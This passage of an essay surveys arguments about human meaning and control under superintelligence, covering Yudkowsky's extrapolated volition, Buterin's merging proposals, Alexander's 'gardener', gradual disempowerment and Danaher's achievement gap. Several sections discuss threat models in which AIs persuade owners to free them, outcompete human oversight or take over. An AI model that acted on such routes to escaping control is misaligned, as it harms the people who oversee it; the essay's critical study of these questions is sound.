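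Another way to keep people trying would be to alter them so that they didn't relax when they expected help. Yudkowsky is wary of this and would rather change the environment first. He suggests that a superintelligence could improve the rules of the world and otherwise keep out of it. Gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so nobody prays to it to spare an aeroplane, and engineers who understand it can use it. Better rules would similarly let people plan their futures together, provided the rules were stable and simple enough to understand. He compares this to courts that follow precedent, which makes the law predictable even when a fresh decision might suit the case better. One commenter saw a parallel in welfare, and preferred a fixed weekly benefit to an official who decides how much money would be good for each person.

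Another commenter expected to lose all motivation if they learned that someone had made the rules easier. That may be true of some people, but vaccines and central heating also made life easier, and people who grew up with them still find plenty to strive for.

### What he does not claim

Yudkowsky thinks that people should themselves grow into Minds, at whatever rate is good for them, and it seems obvious to him that the Culture's citizens ought to do the same. He doesn't want to ban minds cleverer than humans or keep them in chains, although an imaginary transhumanist in *Amputation of Destiny* accuses him of this. Once people had grown up, they could decide what sort of galaxy to create, and might then create powerful new Minds from the start.

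Yudkowsky wants the first superintelligence to lack subjective experience, if possible, because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of sentient mind. He also has a technical reason. A superintelligence that models human minds in detail might create conscious beings by accident, so it would need a test for which computations are not people. He thinks building a machine without experience is probably easier than devising this test.

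A machine with no inner life can't be the main character, because it isn't a character at all. But the woman with the theatre is just as redundant even if the machine that secures it feels nothing. The machine must also hold back so that people have something left to do. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines the machine setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background like the laws of nature, and vanishing when people no longer need it. He adds that he must not program this picture into the machine, because it is only his own.

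### Leaving the choice to humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes programming an AI with a procedure for finding out what humanity wants. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done as he asked without helping him. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone and to much harder questions. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent.

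Yudkowsky tries to keep the choice with humanity. His procedure is only a starting point, which the machine should replace if people would want some other arrangement on reflection. If they would want no such machine, it should shut itself down. He thinks the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't yet made, the machine should leave the options open and wait. As people became wiser, their actual votes would gradually replace the machine's predictions. For these reasons he says that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god, even a humane external god".

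It is doubtful that people would be in charge during the early period, because the machine would act on a prediction of what they would want and might overrule what they do want. By Yudkowsky's own test, a woman could ask what difference her campaigning or voting would make. Her present decision would count for something, but a prediction that her wiser self would be horrified by it could outweigh it. The future would then depend on human wishes but not much on human effort, and the meaning premise requires effort. Yudkowsky could answer that the period is temporary and that people's efforts would count afterwards, but this would happen only if humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to favour it.

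The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why* that Yudkowsky would still be choosing the procedure, and that many people would see his attempt to put a machine in control of the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replied that a person who offers to divide a pie fairly among three people behaves better than one who grabs all of it. This is a good answer to a charge of selfishness but a weaker one to Hanson, since nobody else had asked Yudkowsky to choose the procedure.

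Yudkowsky's procedure might also produce something like the Culture, if that is what people would want on reflection. He seems to accept this kind of risk. He says that ending up in a 5 per cent minority whose ideals lose would still be better than being dead, and he says the same about putting a humane god in charge if his procedure failed. He therefore ranks survival above human control.

Yudkowsky has since become less confident in the procedure. A later Arbital page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, calls it far too difficult for a first attempt and recommends starting with a machine that has a limited task. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky says that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try it at all, even with a long time to think. The note concerns a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in one method of combining people's wishes. Under that method, if 1 per cent of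 the population truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else, they could demand control of all the resources in return for not doing so.

### Who would overshadow whom

A reader called Zubon pointed out in the comments on *Amputation of Destiny* that if people can grow into Minds, at least one in six billion would want to do so as fast as possible. That person could get there first and make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, leaving them to live under a human Mind instead of a machine one. Yudkowsky replied that a single authority could fence off those who grew too fast, or slow down their experience of time so that everyone's abilities rose at a similar pace as measured by an outside clock.

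Another commenter thought that different speeds would split society, because people care how fast their friends are running, and would push people to alter themselves faster than was good for them. Both of Yudkowsky's remedies also need an enforcer to hold back minds far beyond the human level for as long as any of them want to race ahead, so the superintelligence he hoped would vanish might have to stay. Even if it left people alone in every other respect, it would still decide how intelligent anyone could become.

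Other readers did not feel the need to be needed. One asked to go to the Culture, and told anyone who wanted a world that needed them to go and live in one. Another had never expected to be the main character and cared only that the story continued. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was reporting intuitions that few people shared, without engaging with moral philosophy. Yudkowsky answered that he could do little more to argue for ultimate values than describe the picture that moved him. But he did not try to find out how many people want the same thing, which matters a great deal if his case rests on what people want.

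Yudkowsky's better reply to readers who would choose the Culture is that people who wait can still create Minds later, but people who have created them can't undo it. In the future he describes, people would lose little by waiting because they would already have long lives and good health.

Experts already overshadow most of us, and this doesn't seem to ruin our lives. One commenter observed that when a tap breaks we call a plumber without worrying about our self-reliance. *Free to Optimize* argues that human experts differ from a superintelligence because they leave so much undone. The best composer in the world has no time to write a song for your colleague's leaving party, so you can still usefully write one, but a superintelligence could write every song anybody wanted.

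Two commenters on *Amputation of Destiny* argued about this in economic terms. One said that people would stay useful through trade, because a country that is worse at making everything can still profit by selling some goods to a better one. The other replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they might make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if someone used the human's matter to build a second Mind, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, so trade keeps the weaker party useful only if the stronger one can't easily multiply.

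The comparison with experts is more damaging to the phrase "main characters". Hardly anyone today has a noticeable effect on the course of humanity, and getting rid of the Minds wouldn't change that. Most people can steer only their own lives and, to a small extent, the lives of those around them. A superintelligence might let them keep doing that while it governed everything else.

Perhaps Yudkowsky can't bear anyone to be above him, as his imaginary transhumanist alleges. He replies that he believes reality is big enough to contain vast numbers of minds far greater than his, and that he objects only to having them on the same playing field. His reply fits a concern about who steers the future, since distant minds don't decide what happens here. But a concern about status would explain it almost as well, because people mostly compare themselves with their neighbours.

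Narnia is a better example for telling the two motives apart. The four children end the book as kings and queens, with as much status as anyone could want, but Yudkowsky's complaint still makes sense because Aslan, rather than the children, won the war.

Some people probably are motivated by status. One commenter argued that the wish for purpose is largely a wish to be exceptional, which most people can't satisfy because only a few can stand out. The commenter proposed creating new people who care little about status, and having superintelligences stage adventures in which everyone gets to be a hero. Anyone content with such an adventure probably did want admiration, but a person who felt cheated on learning that the villains could never have won wanted to make a difference.

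## Plans to keep people in charge, and the case for machine rule

Yudkowsky compared the Culture with the same society without its Minds, which left open whether people could run such a society by themselves. Vitalik Buterin took up that question in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He concluded that people much like those alive today could not control superintelligent machines for long and should aim to become part of the superintelligence instead. If he is right, the feasibility premise is false for people who stay as they are, and its truth for everyone else depends on whether merging with machines works.

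### Why Buterin expects people to become pets

Buterin asked people for a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture. He thought life there looked good on the surface, but that the Minds were completely in charge and people were their pawns. He quoted the writer Gavin Leech, who had noticed that humans in the novels who seem to be protagonists and do something important are almost always agents of an AI.

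In other science fiction, such as *Star Trek*, unenhanced people give the orders and very capable machines obey. Buterin thinks this could not last, partly because a human commander would know less and be less intelligent than the machine, so civilisations that let their machines decide would outcompete those that insisted on human control. He suspects that *Star Trek* shows a brief stage before starships run themselves and no longer have hallways or artificial gravity.

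Buterin also thinks the machines could persuade people to free them. He compares them to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and asks whether the adult could get the child to sign a release if they talked for long enough. He hasn't run the experiment, but his instinctive answer is a strong yes.

The story of the child applies only if the machine wants to be free. A machine that wanted just to do what its owner wished would have no use for the signature. The argument from competition is harder to answer, because the owners themselves would hand over their decisions to keep up. That argument depends on rivals being able to win by handing over theirs. A world government could get rid of the rivals, but Buterin doesn't trust anyone with that much power, and neither did most of the people who answered his informal polls.

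Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, offers chess as a counterexample to Buterin's argument. Chess is very competitive and computers play it far better than people, yet the world champion is still human. Nielsen sees some truth in the argument but thinks it applies less widely than it seems to. Chess is a special case, though, because organisers can exclude computers and spectators want to watch people. In war, no organiser can exclude an army commanded by a machine. People may be able to keep control of activities whose rules they can enforce, but that would leave out most wars and much of business.

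Nielsen also doubts that people have so much control to lose. Much of what we do already responds to systems far larger than any of us. He points out that researchers who justify their work on superintelligence by asking what would happen if China built it first have already given up a lot of their agency to such a system.

Another proposal is to have many AIs of roughly equal power, so that none can dominate. Buterin has some experience of this kind of balance from Ethereum, whose community has tried to stop any one program from running most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45 per cent. But this took deliberate effort, and he expects superintelligences that can improve themselves to be much harder to balance. Even if they stayed balanced, people might be the pets of several machines instead of one.

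So he proposes a closer union of people and machines. It would start with tools that keep people involved, such as an image editor in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a computer, would then cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps might include biological changes to the brain and "uploading", or running a person's mind on a computer. He thinks people have to go this far because someone will eventually build a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, and people who work their tools by hand could not compete with it.

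Buterin admits that these steps are irreversible and could give powerful people even more advantages, so he would like a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work. He also thinks his path might be safer than building separate machines, because people who give feedback at every step have less reason to leave the high-level planning to an AI.

### His later statements

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin says he wants a world that preserves human agency. He thinks people should have the knowledge and resources to shape their own destinies, and that nobody, including "superintelligent bots", should interfere with their ability to do so. He wants developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind" rather than new forms of intelligent life that can sustain themselves.

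The criticism he found most compelling was that there may not be enough time. If superintelligence is about six years away, people can't wait for good brain-computer interfaces. He therefore suggests laws that make users and others pay for the harm their AI does and, if that isn't enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. He accepts that this is a stopgap, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now. TheGPU limits would provide a few years at most, and the project might need decades.

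In July 2025 Buterin replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company builds superintelligences that turn against humanity. He rejected the assumption that we must build one dominant AI and make sure it is on our side. He wanted individuals to have AIs that are loyal to them, running on their own devices. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed that we don't have to build a single dominant AI and said he would prefer international coordination. But in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) objected that in his scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He also feared that AIs six months behind the leader would be too weak to defend people from it. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months matters less if a takeover needs factories and other physical infrastructure that take years to build. They disagree mostly about speed, and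 there isn't much evidence on that.

Buterin repeated his opposition to machine rule several times in 2026. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported in February that he had rejected futures in which AI leaves everyone "retired". Later that month, a developer described an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. According to ForkLog, Buterin answered that such projects would make an "irreversible anti-human outcome" more likely once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous.

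Buterin's clearest statement of the underlying value came in March, in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026). He says that people want to do more than receive, watch and enjoy things, and that they want their actions to have meaning and to affect the people and things they care about. This is very close to the meaning premise, except that he presents it as a fact about human psychology, so it could be true of most people and false of some. Leech thinks only a few people need to be needed, or at least that only a few need it enough to give up many comforts.

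In the same piece, Buterin compares the AI he wants to a bicycle for the mind, and the AI he fears to a car in which you are supposed to fall asleep. He concedes that the bicycle is harder to scale up quickly. This is awkward for him because his own argument against *Star Trek* implies that people who hand control to AI will outcompete those who keep it. He expects most people to like the bicycle better, which would help it succeed in consumer markets but not in military competition.

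### Who would decide, and whose efforts would count

Other writers have proposed different ways to divide power between people and machines. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described possible futures with advanced AI, including ones where the AI is a benevolent dictator, a gatekeeper or a protector god. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny". The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, proposed aiming for "viatopia".

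| Arrangement | Who makes the decisions that shape society | What people's efforts could change |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | A superintelligence, openly | Their own lives and relationships |
| Gatekeeper | People, except that a superintelligence stops anyone from building another | Almost everything below a ceiling on technology |
| Protector god | People, as far as they can tell, but a hidden superintelligence steps in | Whatever it leaves alone |
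| AI Nanny | An AI somewhat above human level, within limits that a large majority of people sets | A good deal, for up to 200 years |
| AI kept as a tool | Whoever owns or commands the tools | A great deal for the owners, perhaps little for others |
| Viatopia | Not settled | Possibly the whole long-term future |

Tegmark's benevolent dictator, a machine, divides the world into sectors for different tastes, such as art, religion or wilderness, and lets people move between them. It enforces a few rules everywhere, including a ban on harming others. Some residents wish people had more say over their society and destiny, but they know that challenging the machine would be hopeless. Residents have less say than citizens of the Culture, who at least vote on wars.

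The gatekeeper meets the objection about meaning much better, because it has only one job. People could still govern themselves, make discoveries and ruin their own countries. However, the gatekeeper would presumably have to limit how far people could enhance themselves, because a person who became clever enough would also be a superintelligence. Transhumanists might find that limit hard to accept, since it would rule out Yudkowsky's hope that people would grow into Minds.

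The protector god tries to make people happy while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Yudkowsky's objection to hidden help applies here, since someone who wants to steer her life wants more than the feeling of steering it. But how much control people lose depends on how often the machine intervenes. If it only turned aside asteroids and stopped plagues, a doctor's work would still determine whether her patients lived. The machine would also have to let patients die whom it could have saved, and many people would think the doctor's sense of purpose does not justify those deaths.

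Goertzel's AI Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would watch the world through a vast surveillance system, control large numbers of robots, work to abolish disease and scarcity, and block technologies that threatened its mission. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This gives people a collective veto, although the machine would have to judge what they would oppose. Goertzel wanted the Nanny to give humanity time to understand superintelligence before anyone built it, so people's thinking during that period might matter enormously. But he would also have the Nanny hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, so the plan would only postpone the outcome for someone who objects to machine rule as such.

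If AI remains a tool, people keep making the decisions, but keeping it a tool is difficult. Gwern Branwen (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act by themselves will tend to outperform systems that wait for a person to approve each step, so users will keep removing the person. Ownership of the tools also matters, because most people's efforts would count for little if a single government or company owned them all.

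Viatopia is MacAskill's term for a stage at which society is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. His analogy is a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. He provisionally suggests that a society in viatopia might have plenty of material goods, a very low risk of catastrophe, and ways of debating that let better arguments win over time.

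The definition of viatopia doesn't require people to be in charge. A superintelligence that kept options open and ran excellent debates might qualify. Human effort would count only if the debates determined what happened next. It wouldn't be enough for a machine to predict their result, as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition showed. If the debates did determine the future, an ordinary person with a good argument might have more influence over it than almost anyone has had before. The debates could also end with a vote for machine rule, and a transhumanist who thinks people should shape their own future would have trouble explaining why that vote shouldn't count.

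### The case for a superintelligent gardener

All these plans treat human control as something good that machines might take away. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who writes as a transhumanist, argues in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) that people never had much control, and that only a superintelligence can protect what they value. Moloch, a god who demanded child sacrifice, is his name for competition that forces everyone to give up something they care about.

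One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. If they all pollute, they earn nothing. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700.

If *k* other farms have switched off their filters, a farmer who keeps his on earns 700 − *k* dollars. If he switches it off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns 999 − *k*. He gains $299 by polluting, whatever the others do. Every farmer has the same reason to pollute, so they can all end up with nothing even though they would all prefer the clean lake.

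Alexander sees the same pattern in arms races, corruption and much else. Whenever people compete for one thing and can get ahead by sacrificing another, those who make the sacrifice win and the rest must copy them or disappear. He thinks human life is still bearable because resources are sometimes plentiful, bodies have limits, businesses and governments often have to please people to succeed, and people can sometimes coordinate. He expects technology to weaken most of these protections. Employers who can replace workers with machines, for example, no longer need to care whether workers can eat or sleep.

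A community could try to wall itself off from the competition, but rivals would keep growing stronger until they broke in. Alexander concludes that the only lasting solution is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", a role that only a superintelligence would be strong enough to fill.

If Alexander is right, the alternative to a gardener is a world in which competition destroys art, love and perhaps consciousness, and with them every source of meaning. The meaning objection then relies on comparing machine rule with something people can't have. Even someone who thinks a gardener would take much of the meaning out of human lives should, in that case, prefer the gardener.

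A less powerful authority could solve the fish farms' problem. A fine of more than $299 a month for polluting would make the filter each farmer's best choice, and the official who collected the fines wouldn't need to know anything about fish. Countries have solved some real problems in a similar way. Buterin mentions the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. Alexander could reply that governments compete too, so someone has to fine them, and the final enforcer must have no rival. Even if that's true, the final enforcer could have a very narrow job. It might be more like Tegmark's gatekeeper than his dictator, leaving people to decide everything else.

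Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) examines this way of thinking. He takes seriously the dangers of both uncontrolled competition and too much control, with Moloch standing for the first and Stalin for the second. He also extends the distrust behind the argument to people. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future when a very powerful agent acts on it, then each person should also fear nearly everyone else who might design the gardener, because people's values differ too. Carlsmith is drawn instead to the habits of liberal societies, such as respecting boundaries, tolerating differences and sharing power. Those habits are a reason not to make a gardener of a machine that serves a few people's idea of human values, though they don't prove that anyone can do without a gardener.

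Alexander thinks people should act rather than wait for the gardener. In *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), he presented a proposal by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project and asked what it would take to tell our children honestly that we rose to the occasion. The people who decide how superintelligence arrives could have more effect on the future than anyone before or after them. They would easily satisfy the meaning premise, but their great-grandchildren might not.

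### Those who would accept being pets or being replaced

Some people don't mind the prospect that alarms Buterin. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people might become the machines' "family pet" and that this could be pleasant, since the machines would take care of us. Leech's doubt about how many people need to be needed supports a more serious version of this view. If most people would happily trade influence for health, safety and long lives, the weight premise may be true only of an unusual minority, and a machine-run society could perhaps give that minority somewhere else to live.

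Others go further and accept that machines may replace people. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit the future. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for this succession and not resist it. The founders of the "effective accelerationist" movement, which wants faster technological progress, wrote in 2022 that they had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), one of these founders, Guillaume Verdon, debated with Buterin whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

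Parents usually want their children to outgrow them, and few people think it tragic that the next generation will make its own decisions. If the machines had rich inner lives and cared about what we care about, we might likewise have some reason to be proud of their achievements. But parents don't normally have to step aside forever in the middle of their own lives, and a transhumanist who wants to live for thousands of years isn't looking for an heir. The comparison also fails if the machines feel nothing, because then nobody would have inherited anything.

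### How people could lose control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even without what supporters of human control usually worry about, a machine that tries to seize power. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, buy and complain, and partly because these institutions need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content, and companies need workers and customers.

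If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, that reason gets weaker. Each manager who replaces a department with machines may be acting sensibly, because a competitor will otherwise do it. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and states that no longer need taxpayers can more easily ignore them. By the time most people notice that their institutions have stopped serving them, they may have little left to bargain with. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial parallel, because they also depend less on their citizens.

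This argument counts against the feasibility premise, because it applies the competition described in Alexander's essay to human control itself. But it does not support the case for kindly machine rule either, because nobody designs the outcome and there is no particular reason to expect it to be comfortable.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing their jobs and their say may well interrupt that progress. Their success depends largely on whether they act early, while strikes and votes still give them leverage.

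Experts take the risk of losing human control seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study, in which 272 participants could revise their answers after seeing what the others said. They considered risks including the loss of human agency and autonomy, which covered "losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory". One anonymous participant kept their estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if nothing changed and 5 per cent with practical safeguards, reasoning in part that cheap safeguards seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another expected people to lose track of millions of AI agents whose combined behaviour nobody had intended. These are individual opinions, and the first participant's figures cover more than the loss of control.

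*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between *H*, people's effective influence at a given time on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Q*, the probability that they avoid losing that influence permanently on a given path. In a society where machines make most decisions but people could easily take them back, *H* might be 0.2 and *Q* 0.95. In another, where people still make most decisions but are steadily forgetting how, *H* might be 0.6 and *Q* 0.5. The chance of permanent loss, 1 − *Q*, is 5 per cent in the first society and 50 per cent in the second. Someone who cares about humanity's destiny should probably choose the first, though someone who cares about making a difference in her own lifetime might choose the second.

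Even where people could still take decisions back from machines, they might be afraid to, because a company that did so would work more slowly than rivals that left the machines in charge. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of pressure.

### Whether a merged person is still in charge

Merging with machines is supposed to let people keep up with them without giving up control, because people would be part of the superintelligence. This would work only if the human part of each merged person still made some of the decisions.

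A fast connection to a machine doesn't guarantee that a person stays in charge. Suppose a woman takes ten seconds to decide something, and the machine connected to her brain thinks a thousand times faster. In that time, it does as much thinking as she could do in almost three hours. Cutting the delay between them to milliseconds saves the time she would have spent typing, but it doesn't make her think any faster. If the machine had usually settled the matter before she formed an opinion, she wouldn't be in control.

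She might still be in charge if she chose the ends and the machine found the means. A ship's owner can decide where it goes even though the crew makes most of the decisions. We could test this by asking whether she and the machine would have acted differently if she had wanted something else. If so, her efforts count in much the way the meaning premise requires. The test can mislead, though, because the machine might also shape what she wants, as happened to Huxley's workers, who got what they had been conditioned to want.

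Buterin's later steps would speed up the woman herself, by changing her brain or running her mind on a computer, which makes it less clear that she is the one who benefits. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in *Artificial You* (2019) that someone who replaced enough of their brain might not survive, even if the resulting mind had their memories and was sure it was them. Gradual change may be less worrying. A woman of forty has very little in common with the child she was at three, and we don't usually say that the child died. But she had a human brain and body throughout, and nobody knows whether the same reasoning applies to a mind that moves to a computer.

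Transhumanists can't object to a merger simply because the result would no longer be human, since moving beyond the present human form is a large part of what they want. Nielsen expects several kinds of posthumanity. For transhumanists, a "human destiny" is more plausibly a future that people choose step by step, with the people at each stage able to recognise the reasons of those before them. A merger could meet that standard if people could take it slowly and stop when they liked.

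Competition would make it difficult for the human half of a merged person to stay in charge. Buterin's argument against *Star Trek* applies here too. Someone who let her machine half decide would be quicker than someone who insisted on thinking things over, and more cautious people would have to do the same or fall behind. Yudkowsky's limits on how fast people grow could prevent this, but only if someone enforced them.

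## Whether achievement survives when machines do everything better

John Danaher, who teaches law in Galway and writes about the philosophy of technology, once wanted people to merge with machines so that human effort would still matter, which is close to Buterin's reason. By 2019 he preferred a life of games. He accepts something close to the redundancy premise but still looks forward to the end of work, so he has had to explain what people would do in a society run by machines and why it would be worth doing.

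### Losing work, and losing more than work

Danaher argues in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017) that people have good reasons to welcome the end of work, but that the technology behind it could make their lives less meaningful. He defines work as using one's skills for pay or in the hope of pay, so mending a neighbour's fence as a favour doesn't count.

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues against work because the system around jobs gives employers arbitrary power, makes employment insecure, distributes rewards unequally and fills people's free time with worry about staying employable. Danaher doesn't claim that people who love their jobs are deluded. Taking a job usually makes sense for each person, but the overall result is bad for most people, much as each of Alexander's fish farmers had a reason to pollute. If people had a basic income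 or something similar, they could stop working and do what they most wanted.

Machines will take over jobs that people like as well as jobs they dislike. In *John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia* (Carroll, 2020), a podcast interview, Danaher mentions Adam and Eve, two robots from Aberystwyth in Wales that form hypotheses and run experiments to test them. Machines might also find the fairest way to share scarce resources, which would leave people with fewer ways to do good. Even in daily life, a machine that makes everything easy can leave a person with little to be proud of. Danaher calls this a paradox because the automation that would free people from work might also spoil what they hoped to do with their freedom.

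Michael Hauskeller (2017), in *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life*, quotes Danaher's claim that automation severs the link "between what we do and what happens in the world". People would still receive the benefits of science and good government but no longer produce them. Danaher has elsewhere called this a crisis of moral patiency. A moral patient is someone whom others can help or harm, while a moral agent acts and is responsible for her actions. Danaher fears that people will become little more than moral patients.

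Danaher's moral example, the distribution of donated organs, covers only part of moral life. Hauskeller objects that distributing organs is an organisational problem, not a moral one. That is true of the logistics, but someone still has to decide whether the sickest patient or the youngest should come first. If a machine made that decision better than any committee, the committee's members would lose a chance to do good. They could still keep promises, forgive their brothers and sit with a frightened friend, and most people's moral lives consist largely of acts like these.

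In 2017 Danaher thought art might be an exception, because it was less clear that machines would make better art than people do. That exception now looks weaker, and *All Play and No Work?* (2025) starts from the possibility that language models and image generators will replace people in art as well as in scientific and philosophical research.

### The achievement gap

Danaher and Sven Nyholm call part of this loss an "achievement gap". They judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how much it was due to the person rather than luck, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and how freely the person acted. They think automation tends to lower the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may walk as far as ever but no longer has to work out where to go. A mechanic who looks after the robots in a car factory no longer makes cars. Danaher and Nyholm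 compare him to a band's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't play in it.

The comparison is a little unfair to road crews. Many people put on a concert together, and a sound engineer who gets good sound out of a bad hall has done something difficult and valuable. Danaher and Nyholm partly accept this. They suggest that employers could put more emphasis on teams, or let people add hand-carved details to machine-made furniture. They are hopeful about the carving, which buyers might value, but admit that emphasizing teams might not satisfy someone whose own contribution had become marginal.

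People can have an achievement gap in one job without achieving less overall. An accountant whose software adds up the figures may move on to harder problems. In a machine-run society, the machines would be better at those problems too, so moving on wouldn't close the gap. The gap would therefore be much more serious there than in any workplace today.

The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) suggests in "Work and Play in the Shadow of AI" that achievement is the core value that work has in itself. He describes achievement as the use of human powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. If achievement requires a worthwhile end, machines could leave people with nothing to achieve by securing those ends first. Without that requirement, people could go on achieving things indefinitely.

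Gwen Bradford takes the second view in *Achievement* (2015), a book Danaher and Nyholm draw on. On her account, every achievement has a product and a difficult process that competently causes it. Bradford measures difficulty by effort, so walking to the shops can be difficult for someone recovering from a stroke. To cause something competently, a person must understand well enough how her actions bring it about. A chemist who discovers a drug by knocking over a flask hasn't achieved the discovery.

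Suppose an assistant who barely knows the rules of Go places the stones for a program like AlphaGo, which beat a champion player in 2016. He physically makes every winning move, but nobody would credit him with the win. According to Big Think, Nyholm worries that more and more people will end up in roles like this, carrying out tasks that a machine has planned for them.

Bradford thinks difficult activity is good in itself because it exercises the will, and competent activity is good in itself because it exercises reason. A valuable product makes an achievement better, but an achievement can be worth something without one, as when someone climbs a mountain and produces nothing useful.

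### A proof that a machine could find

Suppose a mathematician spends three years proving a conjecture. A machine could affect the value of her achievement in several ways, which people often fail to distinguish.

| The machine | Was the proof hard for her, and did she understand it? | Did other people learn the result from her? |
|---|---|---|
| Can't prove the conjecture | Yes | Yes |
| Could prove it, but nobody asks | Yes | Yes |
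| Has proved it, but nobody has seen the proof | Yes | Yes |
| Has published a proof, which she refuses to read | Yes | No, unless hers explains more |
| Gives her each step | Only partly | No |

By Bradford's standard, the mathematician's work is equally difficult and competent in the first four versions. The machine's ability doesn't make the problem easier for him, just as a gifted colleague in the next office wouldn't make it easier unless he helped. So an achievement isn't lessened just because a machine could have done the same thing.

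The machine can still reduce how much difference she makes. If there was a 0.9 chance that somebody would have asked it for the proof that year, her work added at most 0.1 to the chance that people would have one. The difference she makes depends on both what the machine can do and what people would have done with it. In a society run by machines, people would presumably use them, so the chance that somebody would have asked would often be close to 1.

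Her aim matters as well. Harvey Lederman (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, recalls that the explorer Robert Falcon Scott was devastated to find that Roald Amundsen had reached the South Pole a month before him. Amundsen's arrival made Scott's walk no easier or harder, but Scott had wanted to be first. Likewise, a mathematician who wants to prove the conjecture first can fail because of a proof she has never seen, while one who wants to understand why it is true can succeed in all of the first four versions.

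Lederman, a philosopher in Texas, has felt bouts of dread about automation since the release of ChatGPT. He once thought that discovery was valuable in its own right and that machines could use up all the discoveries. He now thinks a discovery's value lies in what it brings about, such as joy, understanding or a cure. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life was any worse, because his discovery was still the one that saved patients.

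This is a good argument against caring too much about being first, but it is less reassuring for people in a machine-run society. Lederman's alien kept the penicillin to itself. If it had stocked every hospital on Earth, Fleming's discovery would have saved nobody. People would be in the same position if machines had already cured their diseases.

Lederman recognizes that automation could end much more than discovery. He thinks meeting other people's important needs is good in itself and that losing the chance to do it would be a real loss. But he denies that people would be worse off overall, and asks what could be more narcissistic than regretting the end of suffering because "it deprives you of the chance to be a hero". This charge is fair against anyone who would keep a disease going to give doctors work, and so against the weight premise in its plainest form, but not against someone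 who would cure the disease and still regret having nothing left to do.

*All Play and No Work?* goes further, arguing that even if people went on doing research and making art, the mere existence of AI that could do these things would undermine the meaning and value of that work. The table suggests that this is true mainly of the difference people make. The paper argues more convincingly that if machines can do research more efficiently, people have less reason to spend ten years learning how, and humanity could lose many of its skills. Fewer people would then be competent to achieve anything, whether or not achievement kept its value. The paper concludes that the threat to meaning gives us some reason to slow AI down.

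A proof that arrives three years late usually hurts nobody. But if our mathematician were looking for a drug and a machine could find it in an afternoon, patients would suffer while she enjoyed the challenge. Danaher similarly argues that it would be wrong to insist on driving yourself if you knew this put other people at greater risk. The more important a task is, the harder it is to justify leaving it to people when machines do it better. So the achievements people could keep with a clear conscience would mostly be those where failure harms nobody else.

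### Cyborgs or games

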